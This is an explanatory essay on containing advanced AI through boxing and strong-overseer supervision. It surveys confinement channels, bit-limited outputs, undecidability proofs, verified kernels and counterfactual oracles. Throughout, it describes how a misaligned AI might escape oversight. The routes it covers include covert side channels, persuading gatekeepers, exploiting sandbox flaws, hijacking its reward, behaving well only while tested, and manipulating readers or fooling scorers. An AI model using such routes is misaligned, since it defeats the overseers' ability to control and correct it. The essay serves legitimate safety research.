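# When boxing and a strong overseer can contain an advanced AI

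## What are boxing and strong-overseer supervision, and what are they for?

Boxing and supervision by a strong overseer are two forms of containment, which means keeping an advanced AI from doing great harm by limiting what it can do, whatever its aims. Boxing isolates the system by restricting what it can receive and send, what resources it can use and what physical effects it can have. Supervision leaves the system more room to act, but an overseer judges its actions and can stop the bad ones.

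Containment matters most for AI agents, which choose actions in pursuit of a goal over time. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen even if nobody means harm, because goals are hard to write down. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014), a commentary on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. Humans come to harm all the time, so a sufficiently powerful robot that followed this law might put everyone into an artificial coma. Its programmers could add a clause forbidding comas, but that would not rule out other harmful actions they had not thought of.

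Developers may also fail to notice that an agent is misaligned. An agent that can tell it is being tested has a reason to behave well during the test, since its developers would change it or shut it down if it behaved badly. We would therefore expect good behaviour in testing both from an agent with the intended goal and from one with a different goal and the sense to wait. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, starts from the position that people cannot rely on observing behaviour for this reason and need another method.

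In a mostly favourable review quoted in the same notes, Brian Clegg thought that Bostrom had given too little attention to basic ways of cutting off an AI's power, up to shutting down the power station. Being able to cut the power is a real safeguard, but someone has to decide to use it, and people have no reason to do so when an agent hides its aims.

### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

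Bostrom divided the available methods into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do, so that its goals matter less. Motivation selection tries to give it safe goals to begin with. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, list the methods that Bostrom put in each class. Under capability control they have:

- boxing, which they describe as physical or informational containment that limits the AI's sensors and actuators
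- incentives, which make the AI depend on a reward that humans control
- stunting, which means running it on inferior hardware or with inferior data
- tripwires, which shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

Motivation selection includes programming ethical principles directly into the AI, as Asimov's characters did, and "domesticity", which means teaching the AI to stay within certain constraints. Developers could also give the AI a procedure for working out better moral rules than they could state themselves, or enhance a mind that is already benign, such as a human one.

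Limiting an AI's capability also limits its usefulness. Alfonseca and colleagues give the extreme example of an AI completely isolated in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals. People would lose the benefits they built the AI to provide. Motivation selection avoids this loss, but developers have to get the goal right, which the coma example suggests is difficult. Danaher explains in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that, on Bostrom's view, developers using either approach must have their methods in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, because it might then have a decisive advantage over them.

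The classes can overlap. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and developers could try to make one by boxing it (so that it can act only by giving answers) or by domesticating it (so that its only goal is to answer correctly). Danaher describes Bostrom's oracle as a bit of both, with a goal it can usually satisfy from inside a box. Even this limited goal might give the oracle a reason to acquire vast resources, because it could need them to make sure that an answer is correct.

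### How a box differs from an overseer

Suppose a small firm hires a bookkeeper whom nobody there knows well. The partners give the bookkeeper access to one account, cap payments from it at $500 a day, and keep the password to the main account to themselves. These restrictions are a box. They protect the main account as long as the password stays secret, and the partners don't have to judge the bookkeeper's honesty or read any invoices. But the box doesn't prevent misuse within the limit, so a dishonest bookkeeper could still pay $400 a day to a supplier that does not exist.

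Alternatively, one of the partners could read every payment before it goes out. This partner is an overseer, who can stop the false $400 payment and approve a genuine $40,000 one, which no cap could do. But the partner has to be able to tell which is which. If the bookkeeper understands accounts much better than the partner does, a well-made false invoice will get through, and so will a crude one if the partner has a thousand payments to read in a morning. A strong overseer is a person, an AI or a combination of them that is capable enough to judge the supervised AI's actions correctly, including deceptive ones.

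Most firms would want both arrangements. The cap reduces what the partner has to judge, and if the partner misses something one day, the firm loses at most $500 rather than the whole business. The partner catches some of what the cap lets through. Developers have the same reason to combine the two measures for an AI. The box limits what the AI can do, and the overseer judges what it does within those limits.

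They can still fail together. The bookkeeper will eventually complain that the cap is holding up the firm's work, and the partner who hears the complaint may well be the person who can raise the cap. In discussions of boxing, a person who deals with a boxed AI and could widen its access is called a gatekeeper. The entry on AI boxing at LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion took place, lists two challenges: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing people to let it out.

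Supervision can fit into two categories in Bostrom's scheme. An overseer can block a bad action, which is capability control, or developers can use the overseer's verdicts to train the AI, which is an attempt to shape what it wants. Blocking makes supervision a form of containment because it still works when training has failed to produce the goal that developers intended.

### Where the ideas come from

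Computer scientists were studying how to confine programs long before anyone needed to confine an AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can prevent the program from reading anything except the data it needs, but the program could still pass that data to its owner. A program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

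Lampson first considered total isolation, under which the confined program may make no calls on any other program. This rule would be enough to prevent leaks, but he judged it "quite impractical". Even innocuous-looking requests to the operating system can carry information, and a program that can make no such requests is of little use. Lampson therefore sorted the channels through which information could get out into three categories. Some run through storage that the confined program can write and another program can read. Others are legitimate outputs, such as the bill that the owner sends to the customer, which could have a message encoded in it. He called the rest covert channels. These were not intended for communication at all, and one example is the program's effect on how heavily loaded the computer is.

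Lampson's remedies were less drastic than isolation. Any program that the confined program calls must be trusted or confined. The customer, not the program, must determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this. Since enforcement could take a lot of resources, Lampson also offered a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry. He thought a trustworthy system was possible, based on six examples chosen to cover every sort of leak he could think of, but he conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

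Lampson was writing about data leaks, where the danger to the customer was that information would reach the wrong person. With a boxed AI, there is also a danger that its answers could influence the intended reader. A channel in this wider sense is any path by which information or influence passes between a boxed AI and the world.

That difference was central to the early debate about boxing a superintelligence. Some people proposed that a physically isolated AI would be harmless even if its goals were bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, answered with a role-play in which one person, playing the AI, sometimes persuaded another, playing the gatekeeper, to release it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2012 that nobody should let an AI out under any circumstances. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an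 oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The idea of a strong overseer owes most to separate work by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose proposals have people judge a highly capable AI with the help of other AI systems.

### Containment by the rest of the world

*Superintelligence 13* argues that capability control methods such as boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without giving people a safe way to use it fully, and that somebody less careful may then build an unconstrained AI that overtakes it. If so, these methods do much the same job as slowing down research, which is to give people time to look for something better. *Superintelligence 13* also suggests that this view may be too pessimistic, since a contained AI might turn out to be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its users' goals,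 or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

How much the careless builder matters depends on what others can do in response, and some definitions of containment take this into account. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, define containment as any measure that limits an AI's influence on the outside world in order to keep it from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. They use "confinement", which is roughly the same as boxing, for measures built into the AI system itself. Their examples are a metal box that shields the AI's radio emissions and code that prevents it from moving physical objects. Containment also includes measures outside the system, particularly "AI enforcement", in which one or more AIs prevent another from gaining the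 advantage. The enforcing AIs must be both able and motivated to stop the other one. In the bookkeeper's case, enforcement would be the bank's fraud department, which may freeze a transfer even after the bookkeeper has obtained the password.

Barrett and Baum use the definition in a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of events would cause an accident, for instance at a nuclear power plant. For a catastrophe to occur in their model, six things must all be true:

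1. An AI can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself.
2. Somebody builds an AI that is able to start this process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not arrive at safe goals on its own.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

In the model, the catastrophe requires all six conditions, so either successful containment or safe goals would prevent it even if the other failed. That is the logical case for having both, but it is not evidence that either would work, since the tree contains no probabilities and Barrett and Baum took its structure from the existing literature. They also count containment as failing if developers never use it. Developers may be unable to, expect it not to work, or want their AI to prevail.

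Enforcement can come from institutions instead of a single guardian AI. *Superintelligence 13* cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that it matters most whether AIs are part of the institutions through which people already keep the peace, and less whether they have the right values. He thinks people trust their neighbours on much the same basis, without being confident that those neighbours share their values.

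### AI services

Much of what surrounds a dangerous agent may itself be AI, and not all of that AI has to be agents. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described today's AI systems as performing services, meaning that they do something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". LessWrong's entry on AI services contrasts a service, which delivers a bounded result within those limits, with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

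*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of a translation system, which takes in text, returns text, and has then finished its task. Deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry could improve the translation without giving the system any goal beyond it. Boxing, by contrast, restrains an agent that may have other plans. Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), treats general intelligence as a collection of services that can do any task, including developing new services. Some of these services could be superintelligent-level, meaning far better than the best humans at their task. The model still includes agents as one class of product among others, but Drexler expects that by the time a powerful and dangerous one appeared, the world would already have superintelligent-level capabilities to manage it.

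The bookkeeper's firm would be safer if every bank and auditor it dealt with could spot a false invoice faster than the bookkeeper could write one. It is much less clear whether something similar is true of AI. That depends on the conditions under which a box and a strong overseer can contain a misaligned agent, and on how much those conditions change with the other AI that already exists when the agent arrives.

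## How does a box work, and can it be made leakproof?

Much of the detailed work on boxes comes from people who wanted to test an AI before trusting it. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how researchers could safely study an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human ability or better across most mental tasks, without knowing its goals or capabilities. Researchers would learn these mainly by testing the AI, but if it is dangerous, a test that could reveal this might also give it a chance to do harm.

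One example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them set the score to the largest number the game can store. An AI that had learned to exploit bugs in the game might then look for bugs in the computer running it, to raise its score further. It could gain access to the internet this way, even though its only goal was a higher score.

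A box for testing must therefore keep the AI both from affecting the outside world and from tampering with the results. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) makes a similar distinction: a sandbox, the engineers' word for a software box, may establish that a program is isolated, but developers need further evidence before they can rely on what they measure inside it.

### The parts of a box

The information going in includes training data, questions and anything the AI can look up. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) suggests withholding whatever would help an AI plan an escape, such as personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and manuals for the software it runs on. Security experts usually distrust secrecy as a defence, but Babcock and colleagues think it is more feasible here because the researchers control everything the AI learns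 from. However, an AI that is supposed to learn human values needs information about people, which would also help it manipulate them. Large language models also learn from huge collections of public text that contain plenty of psychology and computing, so they have already learned much of what this restriction would withhold.

Besides reading the AI's answers, researchers read log files and inspect the AI's internal state, so information also leaves the box through these two channels. Babcock and colleagues want the AI to have no direct control over them, so that a researcher who looks inside sees the computation that actually took place rather than a display the AI has chosen.

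Developers can limit an AI's physical effects by giving it no robots or laboratory equipment. But any running computer draws power, gives off heat and emits radio signals, all of which vary with its work and so can carry information out. An air gap, meaning no network connection, does not remove these channels. It also does not protect the test data or the hardware from tampering, which is why Babcock and colleagues consider it insufficient.

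Limiting the AI's processing, memory and storage also limits how long it can spend looking for a way out. Developers already set such limits on ordinary AI agents. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, restricted network access and a resource quota. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that an agent should have no access to passwords or other credentials unless someone explicitly grants it.

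An AI that remembers its researchers between sessions can learn how each of them reacts. Developers can start every session afresh, but they also have to look for unintended memory, such as data left on a disk. Information might also pass between two experiments on the same hardware, so Babcock and colleagues require the box to isolate the experiments from each other.

Finally, people need to be able to stop the AI and start again from a clean state. Tripwires can stop it automatically, and Babcock and colleagues distinguish two types. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to how the program is running, for example if the AI has modified itself. The AI should be unable to remove its tripwires or study them in detail. Developers may also switch a tripwire off if it gives too many false alarms.

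After a shutdown, a secure reset returns the hardware to its original condition. Babcock and colleagues also want every run to be reproducible, with any randomness coming from a recorded starting number. Researchers who see something odd can then repeat the run exactly and watch more closely.

No existing product met all these requirements in 2016. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they checked had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They therefore recommend several layers of protection, each of a different kind, with alarms between them, so that a single flaw is not enough for the AI to escape.

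Extra layers can add less protection than they seem to. Suppose an AI has a one in ten chance of getting through each of three layers. If the chances are independent, it gets through all three one time in a thousand. But an AI skilled enough to defeat the first layer is probably better than average at defeating the second, so the true figure will be higher. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents in which agents bypassed their sandboxes, and proposes sending all of an agent's traffic through a separate mediator that the hardware isolates from the agent.

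### What a tighter box costs

Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden the developers:

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | No accumulated information about researchers between runs, extra outside supervision, specialised hardware |
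| Heavy | Severe loss of speed, convenience or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, running the AI entirely on encrypted data, a very inaccessible data centre |

They think light measures are unlikely to hold a superintelligence, and that developers in a race would reject heavy ones because anyone who adopted them would fall behind. Even light measures can be too much trouble. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, based on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents run them without a sandbox.

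Developers give up useful information when they restrict what a boxed AI can say. Suppose a laboratory has 16 candidate antibiotics and enough money to test one, and a boxed AI has studied the data on all of them. In the tightest arrangement, it can reply only with a number from 1 to 16. This is useful if the AI chooses well, but it can't explain its choice or tell the chemists that all 16 are poor and a seventeenth would work.

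The laboratory could loosen the box a little by adding "none of these" to the list, along with a menu of standard reasons. Or it could let the AI write a two-page report. The chemists could then follow its reasoning and perhaps learn how to make a better drug. But a misaligned AI could use the report to argue that a safety test is unnecessary, or to describe a molecule whose effects the chemists do not understand. The report is both more useful and more dangerous than the number because it can change the chemists' minds about more things.

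### What a bit limit does and does not bound

We can measure the output channel's capacity in bits. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so an answer chosen from 16 options carries at most 4 bits (2⁴ = 16). A thousand such answers carry at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, which is about as much as a short paragraph of plain text.

The AI reaches this maximum only if all 16 answers are equally likely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) relies on a theorem that a hidden message can carry no more information than the entropy of the output, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. If one answer comes up half the time and the other 15 are equally likely, the entropy is about 3 bits, so the AI could hide no more than that per answer on average.

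A bit limit is most useful against the theft of large amounts of data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a preliminary control that restricts the flow of data out of the places where the company keeps its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a model's weights took up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, an AI that could send out only 4 bits per answer would need 2 trillion answers to send a full copy of itself.

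But an answer within the limit can still have enormous consequences. If a government asks a boxed AI whether a warning of a missile attack is genuine, the AI's one-bit reply could start a war. The harm depends on what people plan to do with each possible answer and whether they can check it before acting. In the laboratory, a bad choice of antibiotic wastes a trial, but the trial should reveal the mistake before any patient takes the drug.

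Developers can partly account for this by controlling which answers are on the list. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes giving an oracle a list of allowed answers, none of which could lead to its escape. To allow more general answers, developers could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and keep every answer shorter. That estimate seems hard to make for an AI much better at persuasion than they are. An AI could also spread a harmful message across many short answers. If the shortest harmful message were 1,000 bits long, the AI could spell it out in 250 answers from a list of 16. Developers therefore also need to limit the total information the AI sends, or stop it from coordinating its answers across sessions, which is one more reason to restrict its memory.

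*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise in which a weaker model writes the full text for users, and the most capable models only answer its questions within a bit limit. People would get readable reports, while the model they trust least would contribute only a few bits to each. Some of the strong model's knowledge would still be lost, because the weaker model has to know what to ask.

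### Chalmers's argument against the leakproof box

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered what a perfect box would require. Developers would create the AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out, watch how it behaves there, and decide later whether to give it access to our world. He concluded that a truly leakproof box is impossible, or at least pointless.

He argues that an AI must have some effect on us to be useful or even interesting, and that we must at least be able to observe it. As soon as we observe the simulated world, information passes from it into ours, so we could learn nothing about what was inside a box that let nothing out.

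Chalmers then asks what a superintelligent AI could do with such a leak. The people running the simulation presumably have some way of giving the AI more access, so it only needs to influence them. If it can talk to them, it could promise to cure diseases or end poverty. Even if it can't, it might know enough about human psychology to behave in a way that makes them want to let it out. We would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well, but the AI might learn something about us from how we designed the simulated world. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed.

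The first part of Chalmers's argument, that some influence must get out of any useful box, is hard to dispute and matches Lampson's verdict on total isolation. The later part, that the AI would then escape, is much less certain, because it depends on how much leaks and what the AI can do with it. An AI has many opportunities to influence people who watch it for months in a detailed simulated world, but very few if they only receive a number from 1 to 16, and that small influence may not be enough for an escape. The argument also depends on the AI wanting to leave, which some designs are meant to prevent.

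Chalmers did not recommend giving up on boxes. He thought they were more likely to contain AIs around or somewhat above human level, and that developers could reasonably hope to observe such AIs for at least an initial period without giving them control over our world. He also considered a simulated world almost certainly safer than giving an early AI a physical body. There is still a case for using boxes early and keeping their channels narrow.

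### The theorem that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They argued in a 2016 preprint that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. In the published 2021 article they used the more careful phrase "total containment", but the proof is the same.

The proof starts with two functions. Let R be the AI's program and D its input, which for a superintelligence might be the state of the whole world. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and otherwise lets it run. Control depends on Harm, so the proof is about whether anyone could write Harm, a question called the harming problem.

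The proof uses Alan Turing's result about the halting problem. The problem is to determine, for any program T and any input I, whether T will eventually finish (halt) or run forever when given I. Turing proved that no procedure can always do this correctly. Running the program does not solve the problem, because a program that is still going after a year might halt tomorrow or never.

Alfonseca and colleagues now describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes T and I and does the following:

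1. It runs T on I, in isolation, so that this step cannot hurt anyone.
2. If T halts, it runs a routine that harms humans.

HaltHarm harms humans if T halts on I, and does no harm if T runs forever. If somebody had a Harm function that always gave the right answer, they could apply it to HaltHarm to find out whether T halts on I. This would work for any T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that the halting problem can't be solved, so no such Harm function can exist, which means that the harming problem is undecidable.

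This result is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can simulate any other program, that its input can include any input such a program might receive, and that it can carry out at least one harmful operation. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

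In their 2021 proof, Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A box that never opened would meet the first condition and fail only the second. They begin by supposing that a box already holds the AI perfectly, so that experts can test it and decide whether to let it out. The theorem rules out a perfect general method for making that decision, but it gives no reason to expect the box itself to leak. The Max Planck Society announced the article under a title that makes a much broader claim, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

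### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that developers need to predict only the programs they build, not arbitrary ones. People can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Even *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), which concludes that the general problem of controlling AI has no solution, accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

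Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but they think a superintelligence that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to be too general to verify this way. CSER replies that developers could build even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

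CSER is right that the theorem does not apply to every useful AI. But AI agents now routinely write and run new programs, so verifying an agent's original code does not verify everything it will run. Each new program also needs checking, and a misaligned agent might design one to fool the checker.

### What a cautious checker can do

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) analyses a setup in which an AI submits programs and a checker decides from the code whether each one may run. The rule is that a program must never perform some forbidden operation. Watching a program run can prove that it breaks the rule, but a thousand steps of good behaviour prove nothing about the next step.

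One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check the even numbers in order and perform the forbidden operation if it finds an exception. This program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. When Pérez-Acle wrote, nobody had proved the conjecture, and there was no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass a test of any practical length, but passing wouldn't show that it was safe.

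But the checker can still keep out every unsafe program by refusing whatever it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle cites a checker already in use, the eBPF verifier, which admits only those extensions to an operating system's kernel that it can prove safe. Such a checker also refuses some safe programs. This is unavoidable, because someone can always write a program that performs the forbidden operation if the checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. A reliable checker will never approve this program, so it refuses a program that never does any harm.

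Random programs rarely cause the difficulty that the theorem describes. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them and found that only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. This is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about a misaligned agent, which would not write programs at random.

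Developers can also block a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, without having to predict what the program will do. If every message to the internet has to pass through one gate, they can keep the gate shut no matter what the program tries to send. This works for operations that engineers can specify exactly, but they can't specify harm that way because the same sentence could be harmless in one conversation and disastrous in another.

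Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose something similar for an AI's answers. A judge function checks each answer before the system sends it, and if the judge rejects the answer, the system sends a safe default instead. The result is safe by construction, provided the AI always finishes its computation and the judge is right. The main difficulty, as they acknowledge, is defining the judge, and this is where the box needs an overseer.

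### Does it help that real machines are finite?

Turing's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A machine with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it has run for 2ᵐ steps without doing anything forbidden, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. A procedure can therefore determine whether a program on a real machine will ever perform the forbidden operation.

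In practice the procedure takes far too long. A program with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods work for many programs, but Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must take on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some programs. It also needs more than roughly m bits of memory, so it cannot use much less memory than the programs it checks.

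A time limit makes the problem more manageable, because if every program must stop after T steps, the checker can run it in a sandbox for T steps and see what happens. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, and only the one that ran each program for its full time limit was right every time. Melo and colleagues recommend forcing an AI to halt after a fixed number of steps, and they warn that an agent that calls a language model in a loop may never halt, even if each call does.

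Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that finite hardware is still not enough to guarantee safety. He accepts that a procedure can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although this may take impractically long. But no procedure can establish that a safety property holds across all possible finite systems, and an AI that modifies itself could become a different system after the check. Developers could prevent the AI from changing its own program, or check it again after every change. Either option would again make the AI less useful, by slowing it down or limiting what it could learn.

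### What a proof of security covers

If developers cannot prove that the AI is harmless, they may still be able to prove something about the box. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, and a microkernel is a very small one. The seL4 developers have a machine-checked proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. This rules out whole classes of common programming errors, including many that attackers exploit.

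seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted. They assume that the hardware works as their model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. They also assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have brought the kernel into the right initial state. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. These assumptions are much easier to examine than the whole kernel would be, but a fault in any of them could invalidate the guarantee.

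NICTA (2013), an Australian research organisation, presented a proof about information flow through seL4's 8,830 lines of C code, the first of its kind for a general-purpose kernel. The proof covers leaks through the kernel's storage but not timing channels, in which one program learns something from how long another takes. Lampson's example of signalling through the computer's load would be hard to rule out for the same reason. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work to prevent timing channels and to formalise the methods so that they can be verified.

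A system built on a verified kernel can still be insecure. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, stresses that engineers must also design and initialise the rest of the system correctly. If they give an untrusted program permission to read a secret file, the kernel will correctly allow it.

The seL4 example counters the broader reading of the theorem by showing that people can prove important things about a particular program, especially a small one written with the proof in mind. For boxing, this suggests putting most of the effort into a small, simple wall and assuming as little as possible about the AI behind it. With enough work, the wall might hold against an AI much better at finding flaws than the wall's builders, as long as their assumptions about the hardware are true. But even a flawless kernel will deliver the answers that the developers have permitted,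 and it cannot distinguish good advice from an attempt to manipulate the gatekeeper who reads it.

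## Can a boxed AI be built so that it gains nothing from outside?

A box has to withstand more if the AI inside would gain from getting out. Suppose a sandbox has one flaw, which a program can trigger only by making twenty unusual requests in a particular order. An AI with nothing to gain outside could run for years without triggering it by chance, but a capable AI that would gain from escaping has a reason to look for the flaw and might find it in an afternoon.

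An AI with almost any goal can have a use for the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, discuss a reinforcement learner, an AI that learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. Its developers intend it to earn reward by doing its task. But if it could seize the computer that issues the reward and stop people from interfering, it would collect the maximum reward from then on without doing the task. Cohen and colleagues call this "reward hijacking" and regard it as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, not a malfunction. Several researchers have therefore tried to arrange an AI's reward so that nothing outside the box could increase it.

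### Why an oracle may still try to influence its readers

Restricting an AI to answering questions limits what it can do but doesn't change its motives. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Thinking inside the box* that such an AI, called an oracle, might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. It could manipulate, bribe or blackmail the people who read its answers, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

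Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) model this worry in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, which was cited earlier as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* for its lists of allowed answers. In their model, an oracle receives a question and picks one of its possible outputs. They assume the worst case, in which at least one output would get the oracle released and release earns the highest possible reward. An oracle clever enough to find that output will choose it, whatever the question was.

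An oracle with no incentive to escape can still have an incentive to influence its readers. Suppose a regulator asks whether a shaky bank will fail this month, and publishes the answer. If the oracle says yes, depositors withdraw their money and the bank almost certainly fails, whereas if it says no, the bank probably survives. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would do best to predict failure, because that prediction is more likely to come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want a prediction that turns out to be wrong because they acted on it.

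### An oracle scored only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle. Each time it answers, a random device determines whether the answer is hidden, which they call an erasure. Usually there is no erasure, and the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the actual outcome, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was to that outcome.

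The reward rule is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't, F is the quantity that people asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule. The scoring rule has to be "proper", which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by giving the true average of F. Minus the squared error is a common choice.

Suppose a health ministry asks how many flu patients hospitals will admit in January, and the device erases one answer in a hundred. If the answer is erased, the ministry has no forecast to act on, and there is a 40% chance of 8,000 admissions and a 60% chance of 3,000, for an average of 5,000. Counting in thousands, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 3² + 0.6 × 2² = 6 for an answer of 5 and 0.4 × 5² = 10 for an answer of 3, even though 3,000 is the more likely outcome. An answer of 5 has the lowest expected penalty, so the oracle answers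 5,000.

In the other 99 cases, the ministry reads the forecast and orders extra vaccine, and perhaps only 2,000 people need a hospital bed. The forecast is then wrong, but this doesn't affect the oracle's reward, which was already fixed at zero. A message designed to frighten or charm the ministry would also earn zero, so the oracle has no reason to write one.

This works only if the oracle cannot influence the random device or fool the automatic scorer. All of the oracle's reward comes from erasures, so it would have a reason to attack both. A scorer that reads a single number from a fixed source is probably hard to fool, but one that interprets several pages of text would be much easier to fool.

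### What a counterfactual oracle can't tell us

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle for 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did read it, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the profit the oracle had predicted. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6.

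The network's error fell to zero in the cases where its prediction was erased, but not in the others. It had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction, which is the behavior the reward rule was designed to produce. An oracle scored on published predictions would have learned to predict 10.5 for the same company, the only prediction that comes true once people have read it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). An investor would rather have known that number, but the counterfactual oracle is better suited to warnings, where people want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

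The questions are also limited, because somebody has to specify F precisely enough for a machine to score it, and the event has to take place even when nobody has read the answer. If doctors ask whether a new treatment will work, the answer is useful only if they would still test the treatment after an erasure. They also have to avoid asking a second oracle when the first answer is erased, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

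Learning is slow because the oracle gets feedback only when its answer is erased. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. More frequent erasures would speed this up, but people would lose more answers. If the question is about an approaching hurricane, they might be tempted to look at the hidden answer, and an oracle that expected this would again have a reason to influence them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away a real answer.

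### An oracle that chooses from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies on a list of answers that people believe to be safe. People always read the answer, and the oracle is rewarded for how well it turns out. If the question is which of several companies' shares will do best next week, the reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

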